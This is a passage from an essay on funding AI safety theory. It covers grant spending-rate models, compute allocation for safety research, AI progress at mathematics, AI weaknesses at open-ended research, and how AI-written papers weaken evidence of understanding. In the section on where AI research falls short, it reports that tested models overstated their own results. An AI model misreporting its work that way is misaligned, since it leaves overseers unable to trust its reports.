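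Cook and Corlouer then looked for the spending plan with the highest chance of success, averaged over possible dates for AGI. They concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and up to 35% if safety was hard and the median date for AGI was 2030. At the time, funders were spending at most 3%. The AI Futures Project's current timeline is shorter than any that Cook and Corlouer considered, so using it would probably raise the recommended spending rate further.

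Fast spending is compatible with steady support for researchers. With η at 0.3, tripling the budget for a single year produces 1.39 times a normal year's research, while spreading the same total over three years produces three normal years' worth. If this guess for η is even roughly right, bursts of money are wasteful. But a funder could provide steady money through one three-year grant or three one-year grants, which are equivalent in the model.

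Cook and Corlouer compared research that becomes easier to divide among many people with research held up by a few problems that only a few people can solve. In both cases, they found that money should be spent faster than under their neutral assumption. The result for the second kind surprised them, and they left it for later work. A likely reason is that a late rush of money can't speed up such research, so it has to start early. Much alignment theory seems to be of this second kind.

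They also examined "wagers" on long timelines, in which a funder expects AGI soon but saves its money for the less likely case that it comes late. In their model, this was only occasionally the better choice. It required a low discount rate and a chance of success that was low now but would rise steeply after an amount of preparation achievable within a few decades. This counts against saving the money, but not against paying theorists today for work that would matter if AGI comes late.

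A funder might still want to keep some money uncommitted. In the model, if the funder knew six months ahead that AGI was coming and could spend 10% of its money in that time, the expected benefit was 36% higher than with no warning. A funder that committed all its money to long grants would lose this option. In a later extension of the model, overestimating the time until AGI did more harm than underestimating it. Correcting a mistaken belief in medium timelines improved the outcome by about 40%, compared with 20% for correcting a mistaken belief in short ones.

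All these figures rest on about 40 inputs, many of which Cook guessed after only a few minutes' thought. The estimate of available money also included $17 billion of Sam Bankman-Fried's wealth, which disappeared when his company FTX collapsed the following month. The model is more useful for seeing which assumptions raise or lower spending than for setting a budget.

Gan (2026) studies a similar question about computing power in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, which models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, research that makes its AI more capable, and safety research. The critical period lasts 18 months at full speed. If the computing power for extra safety work comes from the customers' share, Gan finds that the company should do more of that work early, because knowledge gained early reduces the danger for the rest of the period. In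 one scenario, the extra safety work cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%.

Gan's model concerns a company's chips rather than grants, and 18 months is shorter than any long grant. But one of its cases resembles pen-and-paper theory. When much safety progress happens without dedicated computing power, giving safety research more chips helps relatively little, and slowing capability research helps more because it gives that progress time. A theorist who needs years rather than chips would therefore gain more from a slower industry than from a larger computing budget.

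### When AI proves the theorems

AI could also speed up the research. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve a mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty until about 2054. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one such problem, about the equations of fluid flow, which AI agents had found in 88 hours.

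On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly one problem in eleven, with very little human effort per problem.

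If AI can do the same for alignment theory, slow projects may take less time. Suppose a theorist needs two years to find the right question and two more to answer it, and each year there is a 25% chance that the research stops mattering. The project has a 32% chance (0.75⁴) of finishing while it still matters. If AI can answer the question within days, the chance rises to 56% (0.75²). The theorist would still spend two years finding the question, which is the part of theoretical work that a funder can least easily specify as a deliverable.

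Levine divides the making of an AI system into defining the desired behaviour, measuring it, training, testing and deployment. He wants mathematicians to concentrate on the first two, where he thinks they can contribute most. For example, a company might want its recommendation system to benefit users, but leave "benefit" undefined and measure how long people stay on the site. The system can then score well by making them angry or addicted. No proof about the system's performance would fix the company's mistake, which was to measure the wrong thing.

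AI can also help write questions. One night in July 2026, while Levine slept, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote about 200 pages of open problems in AI safety. He then asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether they were unsolved, clearly stated and plausibly relevant to safety. The problems that passed became the starting list for Math for AI Safety, a public repository Levine set up so mathematicians could work on them together.

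During this check, GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in Critch's published theorem about proofs of limited length, which supports the realistic version of FairBot. It proposed a repair, and Critch corrected the theorem. Finding the gap might once have taken a researcher months.

So clear questions are no longer scarce, but it is still rare to have a good reason to think that answering a particular one would make AI safer. A problem can be unsolved, precise and about AI without having much to do with the danger. Precise questions can also be expensive to produce if someone has to prepare a reliable way to check the answers. Most of the budget for Epoch AI's *Open Problems*, a collection of unsolved mathematical problems with programs that check proposed solutions, pays mathematicians to formulate the problems and build the checkers.

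### Where AI research still falls short

AI has done much less well at deciding what to study, which is a broader task than proving a stated theorem. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether AI models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The tested models had never seen the published method, which teaches a model from its own previous mistakes. Their best attempt achieved 15% of the published method's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The models' own reports overstated their results.

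This failure is informative because the task had a clear score for whether a method worked, and the models still didn't find a good one. Theorists often have to find good ideas without such a score. But the test covered only one human invention, and a different one might have been easier to match.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which AI agents had less guidance. Researchers gave the agents the central question of an unpublished paper and had the paper's authors judge the answer. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the authors rejected both results.

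METR found a similar weakness in its latest tests of skills that matter for automating AI research, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of these tests depended on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are close to what a theorist does when choosing a research direction.

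In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They also expect people and organisations, more than AI's abilities, to limit how fast society changes. If they're right, human theorists have longer to produce something useful. But the same organisations might take years to adopt a new theory, so some of the extra time would go on persuading companies to use it.

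Todd disagrees that this gap will last. In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (2026), he argues that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check and is improving quickly at almost all of them. He thinks research taste and conceptual reasoning may be improving more slowly, but he expects four more years of current trends to produce superhuman performance on many hard-to-check tasks. Better learning methods could make this happen much sooner.

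Even on Todd's account, people might still be better than AI at judging what to study for a few years. A three-year grant starting in early 2027 would cover much of that period, while a theorist who spent the first year moving between short contracts would lose a large part of it. This is a reason to start long grants for theory now rather than plan to offer them in 2030. The case is strongest for work on choosing and defining problems, and much weaker for long proofs of theorems already stated.

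### Papers as evidence of understanding

Reviewers have treated a good paper as a sign that its author understands the subject. If AI can easily produce the paper, including its proofs, funders can infer less from it about the author's understanding.

Suppose a funder thinks a grantee is equally likely to understand a problem well or badly. Without AI, 80% of grantees who understand it well would produce a good paper within a year, compared with 20% of the others. A good paper should then raise the funder's confidence that the grantee understands the problem well from 50% to 80%. If AI raises those rates to 95% and 70%, the same paper should raise the funder's confidence to only 58%. Not producing a good paper becomes stronger evidence of poor understanding, but fewer grantees will fail to produce one.

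Conference organisers have already changed their rules for this reason. The committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, thinks AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them (*STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, 2026). It therefore limits each author to five submissions, makes submissions public with their authors' names, and requires a video for each paper in which an author explains the work. The previous two conferences received about 800 submissions, while the public list for 2027 had 1,665 in November.

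A computer-checked proof doesn't solve this problem, because it can't show whether the grantee knows which of the proof's assumptions matter. A researcher who understands the work should be able to say what would make the result useless in practice and which assumption to weaken next.

AI safety funders who ask for deliverables could add a conversation of this kind to their reviews, and the Alignment Project could use its existing monthly calls for this. An hour with two experts for each of the 460 grants that Coefficient and Manifund made in 2025 would have taken 920 hours of the experts' time, only about half of one person's working year. Finding experts who can tell a good answer from a merely fluent one would be harder, particularly if the grantee has rehearsed with an AI model.
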